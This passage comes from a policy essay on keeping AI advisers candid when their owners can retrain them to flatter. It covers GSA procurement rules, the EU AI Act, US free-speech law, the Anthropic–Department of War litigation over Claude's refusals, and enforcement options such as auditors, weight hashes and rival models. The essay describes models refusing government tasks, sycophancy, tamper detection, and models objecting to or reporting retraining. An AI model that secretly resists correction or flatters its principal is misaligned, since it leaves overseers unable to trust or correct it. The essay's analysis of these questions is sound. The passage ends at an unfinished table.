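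Vendors disliked the ownership term for commercial reasons. BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) that the term could cover fine-tuning that improves a vendor's general product. BSA wanted vendors to keep ownership of custom work and license it to the government. That would give the vendor, as well as the government, some control over the weights, though the vendor would have little commercial reason to use that control against an important customer.

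The March draft stated that it did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so its ban on refusals differed from a right to retrain. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that GSA was targeting refusals during use, not the model's underlying behavior, but warned that the difference might be small in practice. A ban on refusals can also reduce candor. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause Major Changes for AI Procurement* pointed out that developers often make models refuse where they can't answer reliably, so removing the refusals might violate the draft's truthfulness rule. For example, when a budget model is asked to forecast receipts from an untried tax, declining may be the most honest answer.

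GSA announced the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It is a "class deviation", so it stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgments. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still run its own tests for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The cap on removal costs is now 25% of the affected order.

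A vendor must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. This warning would be useful if the vendor had changed the model on its own initiative, but an agency whose head had ordered the change would already know about it.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer that forbids customers to train its model on an official's approval, in order to protect candor, could therefore rely on that term only where it didn't conflict with the clause.

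Civil liberties groups see a risk of political pressure. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final version better balanced than the drafts, but thinks an official could still use the accuracy duty to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and fears that it could become a label for whatever the government dislikes. An agency head could, for example, call a pessimistic forecast inaccurate and suspend the model until the vendor offered a more optimistic one. The vendor might not complain publicly. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, a court ruling backing the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain could make contractors warier of publicizing disputes.

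### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act covers people who modify models, but their duties depend on the size of the change and the use of the system. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original counts as its provider, with duties limited to the modification.

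Retraining for agreement would fall far below that threshold. The warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues made two passes through 3,667 replies. At a generous 500 tokens (word fragments) per reply, that is about 3.7 million tokens. For a given model, the computing power used in training rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so if the developer had trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion. The retraining would have to be more than a million times larger to reach it. Even then, the ministry's duties would mostly be paperwork, and none would require a candid model.

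The Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect later and are more demanding. They cover listed uses such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes responsible for meeting the provider's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. A ministry that retrained its benefits system to approve fewer claims because the minister wanted low figures could therefore be in serious legal trouble. Budget forecasting isn't on the list, although a bad forecast might lead to cuts that affect as many claimants.

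### Can a law compel candor?

A private owner in the United States could object that a duty of candor violates the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to dictate what people say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A law that barred private models from praising their owners' plans would restrict speech based on its content, and courts usually strike down such laws unless they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Protecting the retired teacher from praise of her novel is very unlikely to count as a compelling interest.

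Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers a model's answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if it is speech, the law can still punish fraud, so an owner who used a flattering model to deceive investors would have little constitutional protection.

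A disclosure requirement is easier to defend than a ban. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services. A consulting firm might therefore have to reveal that it had trained its model on its chief executive's ratings. But the Court read that rule narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), and a firm could argue that a compulsory warning about "sycophancy" is controversial because researchers agree so little about what the word means.

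The minister can't raise this objection, because the First Amendment protects people from the government, and a government department can't invoke it against its own legislature. Free speech law therefore gives the most protection to the private owner, who also has the strongest philosophical claim to an agreeable model, and none to the minister, whose claim is the weakest.

A government has more freedom when it buys advice than when it regulates it, but there are still limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose which programs to fund but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside those programs. The federal government can therefore insist on truthful models for its own agencies, but it would find it much harder to require a vendor to change the model it sells to everyone else.

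Congress funded lawyers to represent poor people but barred them from arguing that existing welfare laws were invalid. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the US Supreme Court struck down the restriction by five votes to four, partly because it distorted the lawyers' role and kept arguments from judges who needed to hear them. Those lawyers spoke for private clients, so the decision doesn't protect an adviser that works for the ministry. It could matter if a government paid for an AI to help people claim benefits and then trained it not to mention their best arguments against the government.

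## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of its Claude models, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could select and strike a target by itself. The dispute is useful here only as an analogy, because it concerned permitted uses rather than candor or retraining. But it is the fullest test so far of whether a developer can hold a government to terms the government rejects. A developer that forbade a ministry to train an AI adviser on the minister's approval would be attempting something similar.

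### From a contract term to a blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department had always contained both limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the disagreement began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Department platform. The Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

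On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Talks continued by email while both sides argued in public. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

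Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

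Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed in early March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on 27 August. In Washington, the federal appeals court known as the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The court cited the danger of judges managing how the Department obtains AI "during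 an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, however.

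### What each side could fairly say

The government's case rests on the principle that elected leaders and their appointees control the military, within limits set by Congress and the courts. A term allowing all lawful uses would leave those limits in place, while a contract that forbids lawful operations gives a private company influence over decisions that voters never entrusted to it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

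The Department also had practical worries, because commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would be a terrible arrangement in a battle. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Department that the company had no objection, but officials could reasonably wonder whether it would object next time. They couldn't find out by reading the model's weights. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

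Anthropic's case starts from a seller's freedom to decide what its product is fit for. Amodei told the Department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and Anthropic, which trained and tested the model, is well placed to judge that. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might permit far more than Congress considered.

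Anthropic also wasn't trying to trap its customer, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another vendor. The Department had worked under both limits for two years, during which it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A saboteur would also be unlikely to write its restrictions into a contract for the customer to read, as Anthropic did.

The two arguments are largely compatible, since the government's supports a right to buy from someone else and Anthropic's supports a right not to sell. An analysis in Lawfare points out that the government needs no extraordinary powers "to break up with a vendor". The courts faced the harder question of whether the government could also shut the company out of other people's contracts.

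### Why the courts disagreed

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest act it covers | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court's view of the motive | To punish public criticism | To respond to a refused contract term |
| Court's view of the notice given | Too late | Prompt enough |

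Congress wrote § 3252 after a foreign intelligence service got malware into classified military networks through a USB drive, according to Lawfare. Lin held that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She found no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

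Section 4713, from 2018, has broader wording. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

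The judges in California and Washington drew different conclusions from Claude's refusals. The government's briefs in California repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin treated it as an ordinary fault, because the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than the national security version, and Anthropic had promptly worked with the agency on a fix. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded from past refusals that trained restrictions could hinder the government, whatever the company intended.

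Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the action, and so did not reach the free speech question, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk, but this is probably an error, since it would be a strange reason to dissent. At the May hearing she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority read the statute too broadly, and criticises it for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

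The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same timeline. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Department had kept buying from it anyway. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Department acted only when the talks broke down. Lin replied, in effect, that the public quarrel was new but the limits were not. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin found it hard to believe that Michael considered Amodei a saboteur when he wrote that.

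The timing can't settle this by itself, because Anthropic gave its final refusal in a public statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before that statement and offered to drop the threat if the company accepted the term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. The memo and the breadth of the measures both support Lin's. Barring military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic goes far beyond avoiding a risky product. Lin was also judging that ban and the president's order to every agency, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only a designation under § 4713, which on its own is easier to see as a purchasing decision.

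Neither court can overrule the other, so the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under § 4713, despite losing in California, unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes. Anthropic argues in its petition that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, also warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), though it had backed Anthropic in court.

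### Limits the developer could not see

The most important finding for candor in the California court's order is that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Department, which was "a purely contractual limit". After delivering a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what the Department asked it. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't intervene and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

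These facts helped Anthropic in court, because a company that can't reach its model can't disable it mid-operation. But they would hurt a developer trying to protect candor. If the finance ministry had received its adviser on similar terms and promised not to train it on the minister's ratings, the ministry could break that promise for years without the developer noticing.

A developer that asked how a ministry was training its adviser might risk having the question held against it, as happened to Anthropic. After one of its executives raised a question about one operation, Michael's memo listed the questioning among the reasons for the designation, and the D.C. Circuit's majority cited the dispute over the operation as part of the risk. Lin noted that the government's record didn't even show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral.

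A model trained to refuse a task may go on refusing when its developer isn't watching, so training can limit a model's use when a contract can't. This worried the government, whose lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter Claude's behavior to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February wouldn't have saved Anthropic.

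By the same reasoning, a government might call a model a supply chain risk because its developer had trained it not to flatter its principal. That would stretch the D.C. Circuit's ruling a long way. The majority was worried about a model that won't do its job when the military needs it. A candid model that gives a general an unwelcome estimate of heavy casualties is still doing its job. But "otherwise manipulate" is a loose phrase, and an official who sincerely mistook candor for bias might try to use it.

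The Department's fear also deserves some sympathy because it closely resembles the taxpayers' fear about the minister. In both cases, someone relies on a model whose answers another party may have secretly shaped. Fortune (2026) reports that at a July hearing, government lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department has trouble evaluating them. That may be too pessimistic. The Department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, and the hidden-objective experiment suggests that access to the weights and training data would help them. Better inspection would protect a government from a developer that secretly shapes a model's answers, and it would protect the public if the government did the same.

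### How much a refusal can achieve

The ruling Anthropic won in California concerned only the penalties and did not require the Department to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". So even on the reading of the law most favorable to developers, a developer can refuse to supply a model that would be retrained to win a minister's approval, but it can't make the ministry keep a candid adviser. The ministry can go to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A candor term would therefore protect the public only if every developer with a good enough model insisted on it.

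Insisting on a candor clause could be very expensive. The agreement with the Department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value. The estimate is the company's own, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. Still, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company. Another developer might well decide that the clause wasn't worth the trouble, and if it gave way in private, nobody outside the negotiations would know.

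On the other hand, Anthropic held out, and the government still wanted its technology. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. A developer whose model is hard to replace evidently keeps some bargaining power even after a public break.

Congress and the public also learned what the Department was asking for, because the Department needed Anthropic's agreement and Anthropic refused. A ministry that holds its adviser's weights needs nobody's agreement to retrain the adviser. If a developer hosted the model and declined to run the training, a government might try to compel the developer. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government could use the Act to force a developer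 to drop a restriction, let alone retrain a model.

The government's best argument against Anthropic's limits would be weaker against a candor term, because a candid forecast, unlike a ban on certain operations, doesn't prevent an elected leader from doing something lawful.

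## Who could enforce candor

Suppose parliament forbids ministries to train official AI advisers on ministers' ratings. The rule will change little unless somebody can notice a breach, can safely offend the minister and has the power to correct it. Enforcers also need oversight, because they can be lazy or partisan too.

| Candidate | Can it see the change? | Is it independent of the principal? | Can it impose a remedy? | Who checks it? |
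|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model | Yes | Partly, but it wants the business | Yes, by refusing to do the training | Courts, customers |
| Developer that has handed over the weights | Seldom | Partly | Only by suing | Courts |
| The model itself | Perhaps, if it helps with the training | No | No, it can only object or refuse | Whoever holds the weights |
| Regulator or court | Only with evidence from others | Depends on who appoints and dismisses it | Yes | Higher courts, the legislature |
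| Auditor answering to the legislature | Yes, with access to weights and records | Of ministers, but not of the legislature | Usually not | The legislature |
| Outside researchers | Only in models they can use | Mostly | Only publicity | Other researchers |
| Staff who disclose | Yes | No | No | Whoever examines their evidence |
| Rival advisers | They show disagreement, not its cause | Only if the principal can't alter them | No | One another |

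An auditor with access to the weights could discover the retraining but usually couldn't reverse it, whereas a court could order the ministry to restore the old weights but has to wait for evidence. Enforcement would therefore probably require at least two of these candidates.

### The developer

A developer that hosts the adviser can stop the retraining most easily, by refusing to do it. It could also keep the old weights in case of a dispute. A developer that has handed over the weights can only rely on its licence and may never learn of a breach, just as Anthropic couldn't see what the Defense Department asked Claude.

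Hosting the adviser doesn't make a developer impartial, though. The developer earns money from the ministry and may prefer official advice that suits its own interests. Users can judge its impartiality only if they know what it has trained the model to do. OpenAI has said that users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, should be able to learn the important rules governing a model's behavior, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That commitment doesn't cover an adviser that a ministry builds for itself on OpenAI's models.

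### A model that objects

A model could in principle defend its own candor by resisting retraining. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have decided that their models should not do this.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, puts not undermining human oversight first, ahead of ethics, during the current phase of AI development (The Decoder). Claude may disagree with the people it works for and decline tasks, but it should decline openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it shouldn't secretly do worse work. It also shouldn't lie, sabotage anything or resist to avoid retraining. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authority, it should stop helping, but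 even then it shouldn't fight the training.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, above the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it. A ministry that used Claude through Anthropic's service would be one of those deployers, so Anthropic, not the minister, would decide whether to retrain the model. The constitution has no equivalent rule for a ministry that owns its model outright.

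On 29 October 2026, OpenAI added a similar principle to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to 日本時事新聞, the principle has the highest rank in the document, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The model must remain corrigible and treat its judgment as fallible even when it is confident. It must cooperate with authorised people who want to monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information from them. The duty also covers human control of future models. A model that disagrees with an authorised decision should say so through legitimate channels, if any exist.

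OpenAI had already explained in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A government that dislikes a foreign company's influence over its AI advisers would presumably agree.

The October version also discourages flattery, criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for a point of view, but the model shouldn't guess at one from what it thinks they want to hear. A budget adviser that followed this rule would write an optimistic case for the minister on request, and would otherwise report the shortfall. OpenAI says its models don't yet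 fully follow the document. An owner who holds a model's weights can also train it to behave differently.

Under both companies' rules, the adviser could object to the minister's order but would have to accept it, and after retraining it might no longer object. A model could be more useful as a witness to the retraining. Engineers increasingly hand training work to AI agents, and an agent assigned to prepare the minister's ratings could refuse openly or report the job. Parliament could give official AI agents a legitimate channel for filing concerns with its auditor. Some reports would be false alarms, and the minister's engineers could switch to an agent less likely to refuse or report the work. But the channel would cost little and would leave humans in charge of the weights.

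Anthropic acknowledges that if Claude always submits to correction, its good behavior depends on whether the people correcting it are good. In the ministry, candor would depend on the minister. A model that refused all correction would avoid that problem, but nobody could check how it enforced candor.

### Courts, researchers and staff

A court can order a remedy that the minister has to take seriously, but only after someone brings a case, and a taxpayer who had only a suspiciously optimistic budget forecast would have very little evidence. A regulator with the right to inspect the ministry's computers wouldn't have to wait for a complaint, but it would be a poor enforcer if the minister could dismiss its head.

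Outside researchers are freer to embarrass a government but have less access. They can test any public commercial model, and many officials use those models. They can't test a confidential adviser that runs on the ministry's own machines. Their strongest remedy is to publish a critical report.

The ministry's engineers know what they rewarded. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 protects federal employees who disclose efforts to distort or suppress research or analysis, if they reasonably believe the effort involves a violation of law, gross mismanagement or an abuse of authority. Training a forecaster on an official's approval could well qualify. But an employee who suffers retaliation usually has to turn to the Office of Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the president can now probably dismiss the leaders of both. An engineer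 working on a classified model also has fewer places to take a complaint.

Disclosure would take less courage if Parliament required the engineers to sign a record of what each training run rewarded, with a penalty for false entries. If the minister asked an engineer to label the ratings "quality scores", the engineer could then reply that this would be a crime, and many people find it easier to refuse an illegal request than to expose a legal one.

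### An auditor who works for Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has made the most direct proposal for policing a government's own AI. It addresses a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Security Agency have every reason to check whether a model secretly favors its developer or a foreign state, and would continue to do so under the proposal, but they have no such reason to look for a bias toward the president or the officials they work for. According to the proposal, every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to the executive branch, and its evaluations are classified.

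Executive agencies also have a lot of power over the developers. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for chips, other agencies enforce competition law, and security authorisations determine which products the government can buy. The foundation doesn't assume that an official will order a company to bias its model, since a company this dependent on officials may guess what they would like and do it unasked. Testing can make this easier, because the access that lets officials check a model also lets them influence it.

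The foundation cites as a precedent the pressure that President Biden's officials put on social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Pressure on the developer of a confidential adviser would be even harder to challenge, because the people it affected might never hear about it.

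Under the proposal, Congress would assign the testing to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, or to a new body with similar protection. The tester would have legal authority to examine models used in government, including the commercial products that most offices use. It would try to elicit any behavior that puts loyalty to an official above the law and the Constitution. It would report the results to Congress and, where possible, publish them.

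In another version of the proposal, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. As that decision shows, legislatures can abandon their own advisers too.

Congress is slow, so the foundation wants independent researchers to start auditing commercial models now. Once companies were used to these audits, a government that shut the auditors out would attract attention. Companies might welcome the audits, because they could tell an official who asked for a secret bias that auditors would find it. For now, that answer is too confident, because hidden objectives are hard to find without access to the weights or the training data.

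The tester would also need a wider mandate to protect candor. A budget adviser that always agrees with the minister might still obey the law, because optimistic forecasts are legal. Congress would have to require a second kind of test, such as checking whether the adviser's forecasts change when the plan isn't the minister's.

#### Getting the records

Secrecy is the first obstacle. In 2002 GAO sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. A 2017 law confirmed that GAO may sue for records. But the president or the budget director can still block a suit over deliberative documents by certifying that releasing them would seriously impair the government's work. A minister in the same position could make that claim about the ratings. The law creating the new tester would therefore have to explicitly bar the executive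 from withholding the weights and the training records.

Many of those weights belong to companies. GAO has reported concerns in Congress and elsewhere about whether agencies that buy AI obtain the data rights they need and monitor how well the systems perform. An agency that never received the weights can't show them to an auditor. Developers would resist sending them out because a leak could ruin their business, but an auditor could work on the developer's premises. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic has given six evaluators from METR, an independent testing organisation, access similar to its own employees' and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement is voluntary, but a law could make it a condition of selling to the government.

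GAO would also need people who can find a hidden bias in a model's weights. Developing an "AI-ready workforce" is one of the five pillars of GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), but finding such a bias takes much rarer skills than using AI in an ordinary audit.

#### How independent is GAO?

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause, according to *The changing of GAO’s guard* by the watchdog group CREW. This is far stronger protection than the inspectors general had.

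GAO's weak point is the appointment of its head, the comptroller general. A congressional commission recommends at least three people, the president nominates one, and the Senate votes. R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* calls it incongruous that the branch GAO audits helps choose the auditor. The last comptroller general's term ended on 29 December 2025, and an acting head took over. Lawrence (2026), in *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield*, warned the following month that the president might ignore the commission's list or refuse to recognise the acting head. He noted that the first Trump administration had repeatedly refused GAO's requests. Russell Vought, the budget director who wrote the memo on truthful AI, has said that GAO "should not exist".

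Congress also has its own loyalties. RNA News' *How 1 bureaucrat’s retirement could give Donald Trump new sway over Congress* quotes David Walker, a former comptroller general, as saying that when one party controls the White House and both chambers, "there's a tendency to rally around the president". A majority that didn't want to embarrass its president could leave an audit unread or cut the auditor's budget. The law could reduce this risk by letting the minority party order a test and by requiring publication after a fixed period, whoever is in charge, though a determined majority could still repeal it.

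GAO probably couldn't order anyone to restore the old weights. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove, and struck down the power of the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to determine certain budget cuts. GAO could report that the adviser had changed, and by how much, but Congress, voters or a court would have to act on that report.

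### When the minister has signed the form

Banerjee and Aarne propose more technical defences against tampering, and most of them would work on a budget adviser.

The simplest check uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. The developer signs the code of the approved version, and a monitor regularly recalculates it for the version in use. If the two don't match, someone has altered or swapped the model. Before a new version is used, several people must approve it, and a log records who they were, which tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave.

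These checks would catch a spy who tampered with the ministry's model, but the minister could pass all of them. The minister would approve the new version, two obedient officials would sign off, and the purpose would appear in the log as "improving response quality". The monitor would confirm that the ministry was running exactly the model the minister had ordered. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could shift a model by giving its bad answers "thumbs up" ratings that are then used in training, and the minister would be doing much the same thing with permission.

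The same system of required signatures could protect candor if one of the signers were someone the minister can't dismiss. That person would check what the engineers had rewarded, approve repairs and any training that used real tax receipts, and refuse to approve training that used the minister's ratings. They wouldn't have to judge the forecasts. An emergency fix could go ahead at once and be reviewed afterwards, so that an official's absence didn't leave a dangerous fault in place.

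Most of the report's recommendations rely on the executive branch. Intelligence agencies would stage attacks on developers' systems, the standards institute would write voluntary guidelines, the Department of Homeland Security would run a center for sharing threat information, and government research agencies would fund better detection. This makes much less sense against a president, who heads that branch, than against foreign spies. Banerjee and Aarne call independent oversight essential to prevent "domestic capture" of government models, but they also warn that official tests for bias are easy to politicise, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

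Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, proposes putting an AI counterintelligence officer in each intelligence agency. The officer would recheck models periodically, as agencies recheck employees with security clearances, and would record which reports each model had helped write. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would know which of its own judgments to reopen. A finance ministry could use such a record too, since restoring the old weights wouldn't correct the budgets that the retrained adviser had already influenced. But an officer there would work for the ministry, and so would probably do more to help a new minister correct those budgets than to stop the old minister from retraining the adviser.

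### Asking more than one adviser

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying AI from several developers, so that officials can use one model to check another's work. Officials can do this without access to any model's weights. If one adviser forecasts that receipts will be on plan and two others forecast a shortfall of 4%, the minister's staff know that the difference needs explaining.

The benefit of using several advisers depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each of three advisers has a 20% chance of being too optimistic. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are too optimistic is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the minister's engineers train all three on the same ratings, that chance could be close to 20%. Agreement between three brands would then make the forecast seem much more credible than it should.

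Models from different developers may also share a fault that the ministry did not introduce. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, found that every model they compared tilted toward the user's leaning. Officials should therefore ask the rival advisers the question without mentioning the minister's plan. They should also keep the right to consult a human economist, who may have learned about falling receipts from a source that none of the models used.

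A disagreement between the official forecast and an unaltered model's does not by itself oblige anyone to act. A legislature could give it some force by requiring the minister to publish a written explanation whenever the two differed by more than a set amount. The minister could still reject the model's forecast, possibly for good reasons, but would have to publish those reasons before anyone knew the outcome.

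### A dominant firm

The chief executive of a dominant firm may control its engineers, auditors and lawyers, but normally doesn't control the courts. A regulator can therefore require the water company to keep records of how it trained its maintenance adviser, send inspectors to copy the weights, and fine the company or withdraw its licence if it refuses. No outsider can easily do the same to a finance ministry.

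The company's own safeguards would not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The regulator should choose the inspector, or at least approve the choice, and the company should pay for the inspections. The regulator should limit inspections to advisers that affect decisions customers can't avoid.

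A regulator can also be too close to the company or misuse its access. These are familiar problems with established, though imperfect, remedies. The company should be able to appeal to a court, and customers' groups should be able to see the main findings.

These problems are harder to solve if the government itself uses the dominant firm's AI. Officials who inspected its models for bias toward the chief executive might be tempted to replace it with a bias toward themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's argument would then apply to the regulator as well, and an inspector who answers to the legislature would be safer. A small country may also have little power over a dominant foreign firm. It can threaten to ban the service, but a ban would hurt its own residents first.

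### When the state controls every enforcer

Suppose a single leader chooses the judges, controls the legislature and can imprison engineers. If the leader orders engineers to retrain an adviser, nobody can enforce a law against it.

Such a law could still have some effect on ministers. In a government like this, frightened ministers probably produce much of the flattery without any order from the leader. A leader who wants accurate budget forecasts has good reason to punish ministers who retrain their advisers to hide bad news, and has the power to do it. The law fails when the leader doesn't want to hear bad news.

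Weaker measures don't escape this problem, but some of them depend less on domestic officials.

| Measure | What it offers | How the leader could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
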